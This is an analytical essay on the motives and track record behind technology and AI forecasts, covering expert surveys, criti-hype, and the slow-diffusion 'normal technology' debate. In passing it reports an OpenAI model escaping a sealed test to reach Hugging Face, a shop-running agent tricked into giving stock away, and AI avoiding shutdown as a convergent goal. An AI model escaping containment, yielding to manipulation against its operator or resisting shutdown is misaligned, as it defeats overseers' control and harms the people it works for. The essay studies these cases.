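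Online teaching succeeded when universities adopted it. In 2014 Georgia Tech, working with Udacity, started an online master's degree in computer science that cost students about $7,000, and it now has more than 10,000 students. They get deadlines, teaching assistants and a recognised degree, which most free courses lacked. Thrun was right that one course could reach a huge number of people, but so far online teaching has helped some universities grow and has not replaced them.

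With self-driving cars, the technology itself was late. In September 2012 Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said that ordinary people would be able to experience them within five years. Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, opened a service without human drivers to the public in Phoenix in October 2020, about three years after his deadline. By April 2025 it was providing more than 250,000 paid rides a week, a tiny share of American car journeys. Elon Musk made a much bolder promise in 2019, of more than a million Tesla robotaxis by the end of 2020. Tesla did not start charging for rides until June 2025, with a handful of cars and an employee in each passenger seat.

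In 1954 Lewis Strauss, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, made the best-known failed promise about energy when he predicted that the next generation would have electricity "too cheap to meter". Nuclear power now supplies about 9 percent of the world's electricity, and American households paid about 16 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2024. The fuel is fairly cheap, but the power stations are expensive to build. Two reactors completed in Georgia in 2023 and 2024 were about seven years late and cost more than twice the original estimate of $14 billion. Nuclear engineers had shown that reactors could work, but that was weak evidence of what they would cost to build.

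### When the sceptics were wrong

Early dismissals of the internet's commercial future also had dates and prominent authors.

| Sceptic | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Clifford Stoll, astronomer, 1995 | No online database will replace the daily newspaper, and online shopping has little future | American newspaper circulation has fallen by more than half, and 16% of retail sales were online in 2024 |
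| Robert Metcalfe, network engineer, 1995 | The internet will collapse in 1996 | It kept growing, and in 1997 Metcalfe publicly ate his column |
| Paul Krugman, economist, 1998 | By about 2005 it will be clear that the internet has affected the economy no more than the fax machine | Online advertising, retail and software had become major industries |

All three knew computers or economics well. Stoll had used the internet for two decades and accurately described its faults, including the lack of a trustworthy way to pay, but he wrongly assumed they would last. In the same article, he correctly wrote that no CD-ROM could replace a competent teacher, a claim that the low completion rates of free online courses support.

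The Nasdaq index, made up mainly of technology shares, fell by more than three-quarters between March 2000 and October 2002. Many investors who correctly expected the internet to change retail in the long run had paid far too much for companies that soon went bankrupt.

### Carrico on automation and leisure

In the 1950s, futurists promised that automation would bring prosperity and leisure for everyone. Carrico (2016) argues that the promise failed mostly because of "successful right-wing anti-labor politics". The machines did raise output, but without strong unions the gains went mainly to the rich. In his 2013 essay, Carrico also blames the lack of progressive taxation. He says that these "were not failures of prediction", because the futurists' real mistake was to treat a political problem as a technical one. The forecast of leisure for everyone was still a failed prediction, but if he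 is right, better machines would not have made it come true.

Part of the economic record supports him. The Economic Policy Institute, a think tank close to the American labour movement, calculates that productivity rose by 62 percent between 1979 and 2020, while a typical worker's hourly pay rose by 17.5 percent. If pay had kept pace with productivity, it would have been about 38 percent higher. Union membership fell from 20 percent of American employees in 1983 to 10 percent in 2024.

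But the machines also delivered less than people had expected. American productivity grew more slowly after 1985 than in the 35 years before. If the earlier pace had continued, output per hour in 2019 would have been about 23 percent higher. Economists disagree about how far pay fell behind and why. Some measure a smaller gap, and many attribute part of it to computers, which raised demand for graduates more than for other workers. Carrico's explanation therefore accounts for an important part of the shortfall in pay, but not all of it.

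Carrico's case is stronger on leisure. In 2023 the average American worker worked about 1,800 hours and the average German about 1,340, although the two countries use much the same technology and produce similar amounts per hour. In 1950 Germans worked longer than Americans. Differences in technology can't explain this reversal, so economists look to unions, holiday laws, taxes and part-time work. In 1930 the economist John Maynard Keynes predicted a 15-hour week by 2030. German workers have had much more of the politics Carrico recommends, but they still average about 26 hours a week over the whole year, perhaps because many people prefer higher incomes to more free time.

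### Which past cases to compare with AI

Critics often cite earlier failures as a reason to doubt forecasts about AI. Carrico lists nuclear power, the paperless office, internet democracy and the leisure that automation was supposed to bring. How much weight such a list deserves depends on which past cases AI is compared with, since it fits into many groups and each may have a different rate of success. This is known as the reference-class problem. AI could be grouped with technologies that people expected to make society more equal, which have a poor record. It could also be grouped with steam power and computers, which slowly transformed economies. Forecasts of AI capabilities since 2021 form another group, and most of those were too cautious.

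A list of failures also leaves out how many promises were kept. Twenty failures would mean a success rate of 20 percent if there were 25 promises, but 90 percent if there were 200. The cases in this section can't supply that rate either, because they are famous, and people best remember predictions that turn out spectacularly right or wrong. In the sentence about cheap electricity, Strauss also predicted that great regional famines would end, that travel would be fast and safe, and that people would live much longer. Hardly anyone quotes those parts, though famines have become much rarer, flying is far safer, and world life expectancy has risen by more than twenty years.

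Judgments about failed digital promises can also go out of date. Carrico wrote in 2013 that a flood of printouts had drowned the paperless office, but according to Quiggin's figures, American consumption of office paper had peaked in 1999.

Proponents can reply that AI belongs to none of these groups, because no earlier technology could do research or help people adapt to it. That may be true, but promoters have long believed their own machine was the exception. Winner quotes J. A. Etzler, who promised in 1842 that within ten years machines would create a paradise where people lived in palaces without having to work. The claim that AI is different needs evidence, such as measurements of how much it speeds up research.

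Asking why each promise failed, and whether the same cause applies to AI, is more useful. High construction costs made nuclear electricity expensive. They also matter for AI companies that need new data centres and power stations, but much less for a mathematician who uses an existing model to find a proof. Self-driving cars were late partly because rare mistakes can kill people. AI that controls machinery or treats patients may face similar delays, while a programmer can often test AI-written code before anyone relies on it. Winner and Carrico stress another cause, that owners and governments decide who benefits, which applies however well a machine works. This is a weak reason to doubt that AI will soon do a particular job, but a strong reason to doubt that everyone will share the gains without new laws or bargaining over pay.

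## Do forecasts follow hope, fear or money?

Critics often explain AI forecasts by the forecasters' motives. Researchers can test such an explanation when it predicts something about the forecasts. If people expect the singularity because they hope to escape death, the dates they predict should depend on their age. If warnings about AI are disguised advertising, people who sell AI should be more eager to give them than people who don't.

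### Dates and lifespans

In the early 1990s, Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Lab noticed that some of her colleagues expected to become immortal by copying their minds into computers. She collected public predictions of when this would be possible and compared each date with the year the forecaster would turn 70. According to her colleague Rodney Brooks, the two matched every time. Maes presented the result in a 1993 talk but did not write it up or keep the data.

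Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired*, generalised the idea in The Technium's *The Maes-Garreau Point*. His "Maes-Garreau law", named after Maes and the journalist Joel Garreau, states that most favourable predictions about future technology fall within the forecaster's own lifetime. This is weaker than what Maes found, because it counts any date before the forecaster's death. Kelly's data hardly support even this weaker version. Only half the predictions in his small collection placed the singularity within the forecaster's lifetime, even though he assumed that everyone would live to 100.

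Whether a predicted date falls within the forecaster's lifetime can depend on the lifespan assumed. Kurzweil, born in 1948, dates the Singularity to 2045, the year he would turn 97. That is just within a 100-year lifespan, but 27 years beyond the 70-year lifespan Maes assumed.

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To*, ran a more careful test. They used a database of 257 predictions made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year, using the midpoint if the forecaster gave a range and the 50 percent date if they gave probabilities. If a forecaster had dated only a weaker or stronger form of AI, he used that date unchanged.

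For 55 of the predictions, Armstrong and Sotala could estimate when the forecaster was likely to die. Only 12 of the predicted dates (22 percent) fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death. This is close to chance, since about ten would fall in that range if the dates were spread evenly over the thirty years before and after each expected death.

AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* tested a later version of the data in another way. If everyone expected AI at the end of their own life, older people would expect a much shorter wait, so age and waiting time would be strongly negatively correlated. The correlation was −0.017, practically zero, so hope of personal survival seems to have little influence on predictions of human-level AI. But human-level AI would not by itself save anyone from dying. AI Impacts points out that the law might still hold for predictions about copying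 minds into computers, the subject of Maes's lost data.

### Always twenty years away

Another old joke is that AI is always about twenty years away. Such a forecast makes the forecaster's work seem important, but nobody can prove it wrong until late in their career. Armstrong and Sotala found some support for the twenty-year pattern, since 34 of the 95 predictions put AI 16 to 25 years ahead. The 15 predictions that had already failed followed a similar pattern.

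Armstrong and Sotala also mistakenly reported that experts and non-experts gave almost identical forecasts, which would mean that expertise added nothing. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, pointed out that their spreadsheet had no column for expertise. They had apparently used a column for how each person reached the prediction, where "expert authority" meant relying on expert intuition without further reasons. As a result, Kurzweil, Good and Brooks each appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that this was an error.

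Armstrong then divided the forecasters by field and found clear differences. The table combines his figures with median dates from AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions*.

| Group | Median date (predictions since 2000) | 10–25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 2033 | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 2051 | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 2031 | 47% | 20% |
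| Others | 2101 | 13% | 50% |

Armstrong thought the cluster at 10 to 25 years still appeared in every group except "others", though he warned that the data were very sparse. The database has only 41 predictions made since 2000, including six from futurists and six from "others".

People who think AI is near are more likely to make a career of it, which could explain the early dates from AGI researchers. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* estimates that this could make expert forecasts decades too early. AI Impacts' *Why do AGI researchers expect AI so soon?* adds that people tend to underestimate how long their own projects will take, but also that AGI researchers may know more. The database can't show how much each explanation contributes. Progress since then makes it more likely that AGI researchers did know more, because 2033 now looks like a much better guess than 2101.

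Early forecasts are also more likely to reach print. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* gives the example of ten authors who are writing books about the year 2050 and who each expect AI in a different decade of the century. Only those who expect it before 2050 will mention it, so the average date in print will be about 2025, although the average for all ten authors is 2050. This bias can arise without any author being hopeful or dishonest.

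Surveys reduce this problem because they ask everyone the same question. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), a later study led by Grace, surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. The invitations were vague about the subject so that people with strong views would not be more likely to reply. Neither years in the field nor number of citations had a significant effect on the dates respondents forecast.

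The wording of the question strongly affected the forecasts. The respondents gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047, but an even chance of being able to take over every occupation only by 2116. That 69-year difference is almost four times the gap between AGI researchers and other AI researchers. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists such framing effects among the main weaknesses of expert surveys, along with the over-representation of optimists. Since rewording a question can move the answer by decades, a smaller difference between groups is weak evidence of a hidden motive.

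The best way to check whether early AGI dates reflect optimism among people who choose to work in AI is to ask skilled forecasters who did not make that choice. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) surveyed both groups in April and May. Both gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. If that happened, the superforecasters' median date was 2047 and the experts' was 2050. Nine months earlier, the superforecasters had expected AI to have less impact than the experts did, but they then raised their estimates about twice as much. If optimism among people in the field were the main cause of early dates, the superforecasters should have given later ones. The experts may have influenced them, though, so the two estimates are not fully independent.

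### Forecasts of disaster

Wishful thinking does not easily explain why so many forecasters see a real chance of disaster. In Grace's survey, between 38 and 51 percent of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10 percent chance of human extinction or something similarly bad. This pessimism is older than today's AI products. Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom surveyed several groups of experts in 2012 and 2013 for *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025). On average, the experts gave about a one in three chance that superintelligence would turn out badly or extremely badly for humanity.

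AI Impacts proposed testing for wishful thinking by asking whether the people who expect AI to be good also expect it soon. Some evidence suggests the opposite. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 AI experts to rate their agreement with various statements from 1 to 5. Safety researchers agreed most strongly that existing methods could produce AGI, averaging 3.57, compared with 2.40 for academics and 2.29 for people in industry. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that the 421 entrants in a forecasting contest also combined short timelines with high estimates of risk.

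Selection may also explain this, since people who think dangerous AI is near have more reason to study safety or enter such a contest. Field's sample included at most about ten safety researchers. But if hope were the main influence on timelines, the most worried people should expect AI later than others.

### Criti-hype

In 2021, Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, offered another explanation for the warnings. He coined the word "criti-hype" for "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype". He applied it to outside critics, such as a writer who warns that an app can control people's minds and so accepts the advertisers' claim that it works.

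*To Be, Or Not To Be?* (2024) shows how this can distort regulation. Early drafts of the European Union's AI Act reflected concern about mass manipulation by emotion AI, which companies claim can recognise people's feelings. Campaigners redirected attention to the harm such systems were already doing. Job applicants can miss out on work because a system is less capable than its makers claim and misreads their faces.

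In autumn 2026 several writers used Vinsel's word in a different sense, for warnings by AI companies and their employees about their own products. The dispute began in September, when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and his previous employer, OpenAI, of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who stayed at Anthropic as its head of alignment science, supported him and put the chance of AI causing human extinction within ten years above 10 percent.

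Richard Seymour argued in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) that warnings of AI doom make the companies' work seem supremely important and in need of enormous investment. Developers can also cite the danger as a reason to build the technology, saying that conscientious companies must get there before reckless ones. *For 10 years I've listened to people say AI will kill us* (O'Connell, 2026) also links apocalyptic ideas to the industry's need for capital. In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (2026), the science writer Philip Ball suggested that alarm might become "a kind of salesmanship" and complained that nobody had asked Hubinger how he reached his number. Ball added in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* that the industry had been allowed to set the terms of the debate.

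Seymour and Ball both accept that Coxon and Hubinger mean what they say, so the two critics' charge is about the effect of the warnings. Supporting it requires evidence about where investors put their money and why. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) separates the question of whether investment rose from the question of whether talk of extinction caused the rise. AI companies' revenue and their models' abilities have also grown quickly, so a rise in investment does not by itself show that the warnings worked as advertising.

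Seymour also argues that the feared scenario is false because a language model has no goals of its own, only regular patterns of output that researchers describe as goals. This could be true whatever anyone's motives are, but a pattern of behaviour can do damage whether or not it counts as a real goal. Ball recounts how an OpenAI model got out of what was meant to be a sealed test and reached the data platform Hugging Face. He cites the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who pointed out that safeguards were switched off and that the engineers had accidentally left a route to the internet. That is a good reason to hold OpenAI responsible, and also to take seriously what such models do when people make mistakes.

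### The reply, and what would settle it

Leigh Phillips answered Seymour a day later in Jacobin's *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* (2026), objecting to the habit of dismissing whistleblowers. Current Affairs, another left-wing magazine, took the warnings literally and used them against the companies in *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn't Exist*. The warnings would work very badly as advertising if most of the public drew that conclusion.

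Many people who gave such warnings had nothing to sell. Vinge listed extinction among the possible outcomes in 1993, when there was no AI industry like today's to promote. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak more freely about the dangers. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to promise not to criticise the company, although he expected to lose shares worth most of his family's wealth as a result. OpenAI later dropped the condition. Such decisions are strong evidence of sincerity but little evidence that the forecasts are right. Independent forecasters also have books, donors and reputations to think about.

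Several kinds of evidence would help to separate advertising from honest belief.

| Evidence | If the warnings are advertising | If the warnings are honest |
|---|---|---|
| Private messages and anonymous surveys | Milder than public statements | About as worried |
| Who gives warnings | Mostly people who gain from AI sales | People with and without a stake |
| Timing | Before share sales and funding rounds | After new evidence about AI |
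| Regulation | Support for rules that mainly hurt rivals | Support for rules that are costly to the speaker's own company |

The available surveys do not fit the advertising account well. In Grace's survey, people in industry and academia gave the same median chance of extinction, 5 percent. In Field's, industry staff agreed most that catastrophic risks are overstated, averaging 3.57, compared with 3.27 for academics and 1.57 for safety researchers. Industry staff as a whole are evidently no more alarmed than the other groups surveyed. But these surveys covered many kinds of employer, and the critics mainly accuse a few leading companies.

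In *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, Jones (2026) suspects that companies ask for regulation because the cost would hold back their competitors. That is possible, but testing it requires looking at the particular rules a company supports. For example, a company that supports a limit on its own largest models has given better evidence of sincerity than one that supports paperwork its smaller rivals can't afford.

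Sincere warnings of extinction from AI could still attract investors. To test this, researchers could show professional investors the same company pitch with and without such a warning, then compare how much they would invest. They could also compare companies that warn with equally capable ones that don't. Meta spent tens of billions of dollars a year on AI while its chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, dismissed the risk of extinction. Companies don't need such warnings to justify spending on that scale, though the warnings may help some of them raise money.

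Truthdig's *Discipline and Punish* (2026) separately argues that the threat of apocalypse misdirects opposition and regulation. Jones also thinks this threat hides everyday harms such as copyright theft and bias, but he accepts that AI-assisted bioweapons and attacks on infrastructure are serious risks. *Examining Popular Arguments* replies that concern about extinction strengthens the case for regulation by showing how much could go wrong. To settle this, researchers would have to check whether laws and news coverage about present harms become rarer when talk of extinction increases.

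### Promises that raise money

Sociologists were studying promises about technology well before the current AI boom. In the 1990s, Harro van Lente described how such promises can turn into obligations. Scientists say that a new technology will solve a problem, and funders set money aside for it. The scientists then have to show progress, while competitors start similar projects because they fear being left behind. In a 2006 review, Mads Borup, Nik Brown, Kornelia Konrad and van Lente called this field the sociology of expectations. They argued that expectations attract money and allies and coordinate people who would otherwise work separately.

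Moore's law is the standard example of a forecast that came true partly because companies acted on it. From the 1990s until 2016, the semiconductor industry published roadmaps of what chipmakers would need in future years to keep to the expected pace. A company that made equipment for printing circuits could then invest in a better machine, confident that other suppliers would have the matching materials ready. Each company worked to the schedule partly because it expected the others to.

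Shared expectations can't overcome every obstacle. Around 2000, Intel expected its Pentium 4 design to reach about 10 gigahertz, but it stopped at 3.8 because faster chips ran too hot. The industry had similar reasons to keep its promises of smaller transistors and higher speeds. Engineers could go on shrinking transistors for many more years, but they could not get rid of the heat.

Armstrong and Sotala distinguish "grind", which takes mostly money and hard work, from "insight", which needs a new idea. Promises should be better at producing grind than insight, because money can pay for more chips and engineers. Armstrong and Sotala used the Riemann hypothesis as an example of a problem where nobody could predict when it would be solved. Zvi Mowshowitz reports that Claude and Levent Alpöge proved it in November 2026, so spending on computing can apparently also produce some insight.

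Investors pay for larger data centres because they expect better AI models, and the better models then seem to confirm the forecast. Armstrong and Sotala suggest testing how robust a trend is by asking whether it would have survived if history had gone slightly differently. They judged that Moore's law needed little more than a market economy and no major catastrophe. The recent growth in AI might be more fragile if it depends on a few companies raising very large sums.

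Company leaders have an obvious reason to promise a lot, although Todd found their recent forecasts only slightly too optimistic. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* adds that these leaders know more than outsiders about models still in development. Their forecasts are therefore worth considering, but their financial interest is a good reason to look for independent evidence too.

Promises that nobody can check are the most open to abuse. In *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, Andreu Belsunces uses "deep hype" for promises that civilisation will be transformed at some unspecified time. Such promises can keep attracting money and attention for years without being proved wrong.

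A warning, by contrast, can prevent what it predicts. If people take precautions and no disaster follows, the forecast looks wrong even if the danger was real. Jones treats the absence of past AI catastrophes as a sign that the industry has been raising false alarms. That criticism would be fair if someone had said disaster was certain by a date that has passed. But the absence of catastrophes so far is weak evidence against Hubinger's estimate, which covers ten years and leaves up to a 90 percent chance that people survive.

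### News coverage and the hype cycle

Industry has a large influence on what the public reads about AI. Researchers at Oxford's Reuters Institute studied 760 articles from six British news outlets in 2018. Nearly 60 percent were about companies' products, announcements or initiatives, and a third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities. Ethan Fast and Eric Horvitz examined thirty years of *New York Times* articles up to 2016 and found that coverage of AI was consistently more optimistic than pessimistic, although fear of losing control of AI had recently grown. Neither study shows that the articles' claims about AI were exaggerated, and both predate ChatGPT.

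Some critics treat hype as a predictable cycle. In the consultancy Gartner's "hype cycle", a new technology rises to a "peak of inflated expectations", falls into a "trough of disillusionment" and then climbs slowly to productive use. In 2016 the investor Michael Mullany reviewed Gartner's yearly charts of emerging technologies and found that only a handful of more than 200 had moved through the stages roughly as the model describes. Many appeared for only one year. *The Economist* estimated in 2024 that about a fifth of breakthrough technologies follow the whole path, and that six in ten of those that fall into the trough never recover. The hype cycle is therefore a poor reason to expect either a collapse in AI or a recovery after one.

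### The sceptics' motives

Sceptics also have hopes, careers and audiences. Someone who has spent years learning a skill may prefer to believe that no machine will match it soon. In the 2016 edition of Grace's survey, AI researchers expected machines to match surgeons by about 2053, but to match AI researchers only several decades after that. They may have been protecting their pride, or they may have understood the difficulties of their own job better than those of surgery. The survey can't show which. Their forecast for AI research now looks far too cautious, since AI already does a growing share of that work.

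Field found that the least worried experts were also the least familiar with the basic ideas of AI safety, while the most worried knew slightly less about practical machine learning. Only 21 percent of all respondents had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as avoiding being switched off. Some experts may be dismissing arguments they haven't read, or they may not have studied the subject because they already found it implausible. In Grace's survey, people who had thought a lot about the question gave a median 9 percent chance of extinction, compared with 5 percent for those who had thought little, but they may have thought about it more because they were already worried.

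Vinsel has criticised the incentives of academic critics as well. According to NEPC's *Start Where the Pain Is*, he complained in 2024 that scholars who publicly condemn technological harm often prefer to study fashionable new technology, even when hardly anyone uses it yet. A critic of AI therefore benefits from the attention that hype creates, just as a company does, and may lose it if AI turns out to be either dull or as powerful as promised.

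These motives leave much of the disagreement unexplained. The people in Grace's survey had all published at the same few conferences or in the same journal, and whether they worked in industry or academia made little difference to their answers. Yet 42 percent put the chance of an extremely bad outcome below 5 percent, while 38 percent put it at 10 percent or more.

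## Why a capable technology may change society slowly

Some sceptics accept most of what proponents say about AI's abilities and still expect society to change slowly. They mainly dispute the last step of the acceleration thesis, from capable machines to a transformed society. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known version of this case in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" doesn't mean minor. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades and think people can stay in control of it.

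### Stages with separate speeds

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish invention, the development of new AI methods, from innovation, which turns the methods into products, and diffusion, the adoption of those products. In an example from Jotwell, a site where legal scholars review recent work, a new version of a language model is an invention, a legal research tool that uses it is an innovation, and diffusion happens when law firms adopt the tool in large numbers. In *AI as Normal Technology*, slides for the World Bank, Narayanan divides diffusion into early adoption by individuals and adaptation by organisations and institutions.

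| Stage | Example | How to measure progress | What slows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowd into the same ideas |
| Innovation | AI code editor | Trials of people with and without the tool | Products must be reliable as well as capable |
| Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps with AI | Surveys | Learning, safety |
| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Economic statistics | Reorganising firms, changing laws and norms |

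Speeding up one stage of technological change may make little difference to how long the whole process takes. Suppose developers need two years to build a model and two more to turn it into a good product, and an industry then needs ten years to reorganise around it. If AI halves the time needed to build the model, the whole process takes 13 years instead of 14.

In their September 2025 guide to AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor stress that most of these limits lie outside the AI system, so developers can't remove them by improving its design. They therefore told readers not to treat disappointment with GPT-5 as support for their view, or a future breakthrough as evidence against it. This is consistent, but it means that most evidence on AI capabilities can't be used to test their main claim.

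They also object to measuring diffusion by counting users. A company can offer a new model to hundreds of millions of people overnight, but diffusion depends on how many use it, for how long and for what. Narayanan reports in his slides that 40 percent of American adults use generative AI, but that it is used in only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. He estimates that this raises labour productivity by 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, which implies that AI makes those hours about 25 percent more productive.

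One of their examples also supports the other side, because slow adoption that looked like human habit was partly due to a badly designed menu. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1 percent of users chose one on any given day. The guide acknowledges that use rose dramatically once GPT-5 began choosing the model automatically. Sam Altman reported that within days the share had reached 7 percent among free users.

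### Why a high score may not lead to wide use

GPT-4 passed the bar exam, but practicing law is different from answering exam questions. Coding benchmarks have the same problem, because software maintainers would reject many of the AI solutions that pass the automatic tests.

Poor reliability may also slow adoption. In a paper announced by the Berkman Klein Center (2026), Kapoor, Narayanan and their co-authors propose measuring agents' reliability separately from their accuracy, because reliability has lagged behind. If an agent always succeeds on the same 90 percent of tasks, a company can hand those tasks over to it. But if it fails at random one time in ten, someone has to check everything it does, even though its average score is the same.

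Company demonstrations have similar gaps. In May 2026 Google announced that a team of agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for $916.92. In their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, Kapoor, Narayanan and three colleagues pointed out that the prompt ran to many thousands of lines. Google also had not released the code, so outsiders could not check whether the agents had copied existing systems. The five writers still took the result as further evidence that agents can work for very long periods without getting stuck.

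Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes can hurt people. Their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute gives the example of a tool that the health-records company Epic made to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate in Epic's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly predicting what doctors already knew. The tool was much simpler than today's models, but hospitals that have had such an experience will want more evidence before adopting another tool, and gathering it takes time.

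Individuals are often less careful than institutions. In 2023 a New York judge fined two lawyers $5,000 for filing a brief that cited fake court cases generated by ChatGPT. Safety concerns probably slow official adoption much more than private use.

In February 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan applied their framework to legal services with Justin Curl, a law student. Partners at large American firms now charge more than $2,300 an hour, so cheaper legal work would be valuable. But the law prohibits non-lawyers from doing legal work and restricts who can own a law firm. Court cases are also contests, so if both sides can produce twice as many good arguments, each client may need twice as many to get the same result. Digital documents could have made searching for evidence cheaper, but litigators used the volume of documents to raise their opponents' costs. Judges also need time to read what lawyers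 send them.

The argument about contests is more about who benefits from AI than how fast it spreads, and it doesn't apply to work such as writing a will. The argument about ownership is easier to test. Arizona has let non-lawyers own law firms since 2021, so if ownership rules are a major obstacle, AI should lower legal prices there sooner than in neighbouring states.

Slow diffusion offers much less protection against deliberate harm, so a reader can accept Kapoor and Narayanan's view of the economy but reject their view of the risks. Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, agreed that average growth and low unemployment fit the idea of a normal technology, but was more worried about AI's risks. In their reply, Kapoor and Narayanan conceded that attackers don't have to wait for organisations to adopt AI. They rely instead on better defences, such as screening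 orders for synthetic DNA more strictly and helping hospitals and power grid operators find weaknesses in their software.

### Electric motors and the missing productivity

The newsletter Understanding AI describes a 1990 paper by the economic historian Paul David on the main historical precedent, the slow adoption of electric motors. Companies began selling the motors in the 1880s, but American factories did not use them widely until the 1920s.

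In a steam-powered factory, a large engine turned shafts, and belts carried power from the shafts to every machine. Owners packed the machines onto several floors to keep the shafts short, and had to run the whole system even when only a few machines were in use. Many of the first factories to electrify replaced the steam engine with a large motor and kept the shafts, which brought limited gains. The bigger gains came from giving each machine its own motor. Engineers could then design lighter, single-storey buildings, arrange machines in the order of the work, and stop one machine without stopping the rest.

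In 1899 electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories, and they took roughly two more decades to reach half. Manufacturing productivity then grew unusually fast in the 1920s, and the economist Paul David attributed about half of that acceleration to the spread of electric motors. The switch was slow because the old factories still worked, electricity was expensive at first, and few architects and engineers knew how to design factories for electric power.

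Only some of these causes apply to AI. An insurance company can use a language model without rebuilding its offices. But David compared the way a firm collects, distributes and interprets information with the layout of a factory, and thought computers would require companies to redesign both. If he was right, companies that use AI can avoid much of the rebuilding but will still have to reorganise how they handle information.

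In 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote that "you can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." General-purpose microchips had been on sale since the early 1970s, yet American output per hour was growing by only about 1.5 percent a year. To explain this, David suggested that companies had not yet reorganised around computers. Productivity then grew rapidly from 1997 to 2004, around the time many companies finished building computers into their work.

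The boom fits David's explanation but doesn't prove it. In the early 1990s computers made up only about 2 percent of American companies' capital, so even very profitable computers would hardly have shown up in national figures. Growth also slowed again after 2004. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy draws a different lesson in an interview that Understanding AI summarises. He says computers and smartphones never showed up as a jump in GDP because they spread so gradually, and he expects AI to continue the existing growth trend in the same way.

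Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson proposed another reason why gains can seem to be missing, the "productivity J-curve". Suppose 100 workers make 100 chairs a day. Their company assigns ten of them to redesign the workshop, and output falls to 90. Statisticians count all 100 workers but leave out the value of the new design, so measured productivity falls by 10 percent. Once the new workshop opens, the same 100 workers make 120 chairs a day. Measured productivity rises by 33 percent from its low point, although it is only 20 percent higher than at the start. On a graph, the dip and the later rise look like a J.

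When the three economists allowed for this kind of unmeasured investment in computer hardware and software, their estimate of American productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9 percent above the official figure. Their model explains how a useful technology can have disappointing early results, but a useless one would have them too, so flat productivity during an AI boom doesn't show whether AI is useful. A better test would be whether the companies that reorganise first later pull ahead of their competitors.

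### Whether AI can skip the wait

In the AI Futures Project's *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, Scott Alexander and his *AI 2027* co-authors reject the ideas that AI will spread slowly and that it faces strict speed limits. Proponents of this view have several reasons to think AI will spread faster than electric motors did, some better supported than others.

AI reaches people over networks and devices they already have, whereas electrification required power stations and wiring. ChatGPT had 100 million users within about two months. Narayanan and Kapoor object that this early use mostly reflected curiosity, and that ChatGPT took about another year to reach 200 million. But growth then sped up, and OpenAI reported about 700 million weekly users in August 2025, a month before Narayanan and Kapoor published this objection. They concede that instant access has probably made diffusion slightly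 faster.

The evidence for fast access is strong, but access does not ensure intensive use. The economists Diego Comin and Martí Mestieri studied how technologies spread between countries over two centuries. They found that new technologies reached poor countries with shorter and shorter delays, but the gap in how intensively rich and poor countries used them grew.

AI can also help with its own adoption, for example by writing the software that connects it to a company's records or by teaching employees how to use it. The blogger theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, adds that companies could record people doing almost any job and train AI on the recordings. This is plausible, but there is little direct evidence for it. In 2025 OpenAI was sending its own engineers to help customers such as the tractor maker John Deere, which suggests that its models couldn't yet do that work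 alone. An MIT study that year found that custom AI tools often stalled because they didn't fit the way companies worked. AI also can't give itself a medical licence or change a union contract.

Proponents also argue that new companies can replace slow established ones. David's history partly supports this, because fast-growing industries that were building new factories anyway were among the first to electrify fully. For AI there are only early experiments. Anthropic and the startup Andon Labs had a Claude-based agent run a small shop, and in one trial it lost nearly all its revenue through bad planning and excessive discounts. A later version reported weekly profits, though journalists still tricked it into giving everything away. In 2026 Andon Labs gave another agent a three-year lease on a shop in San Francisco and the job of hiring human staff. New companies are likely to matter most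 in trades that anyone can enter and least in fields like law, where the rules keep them out.

The fourth reply is that an AI system that improves itself doesn't need to wait for the public to use it. In September 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor thought AI developers were far from building one, though they admitted that doing so would make their thesis more likely to be wrong. Their judgement is harder to defend now that METR has estimated, in November 2026, that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI.

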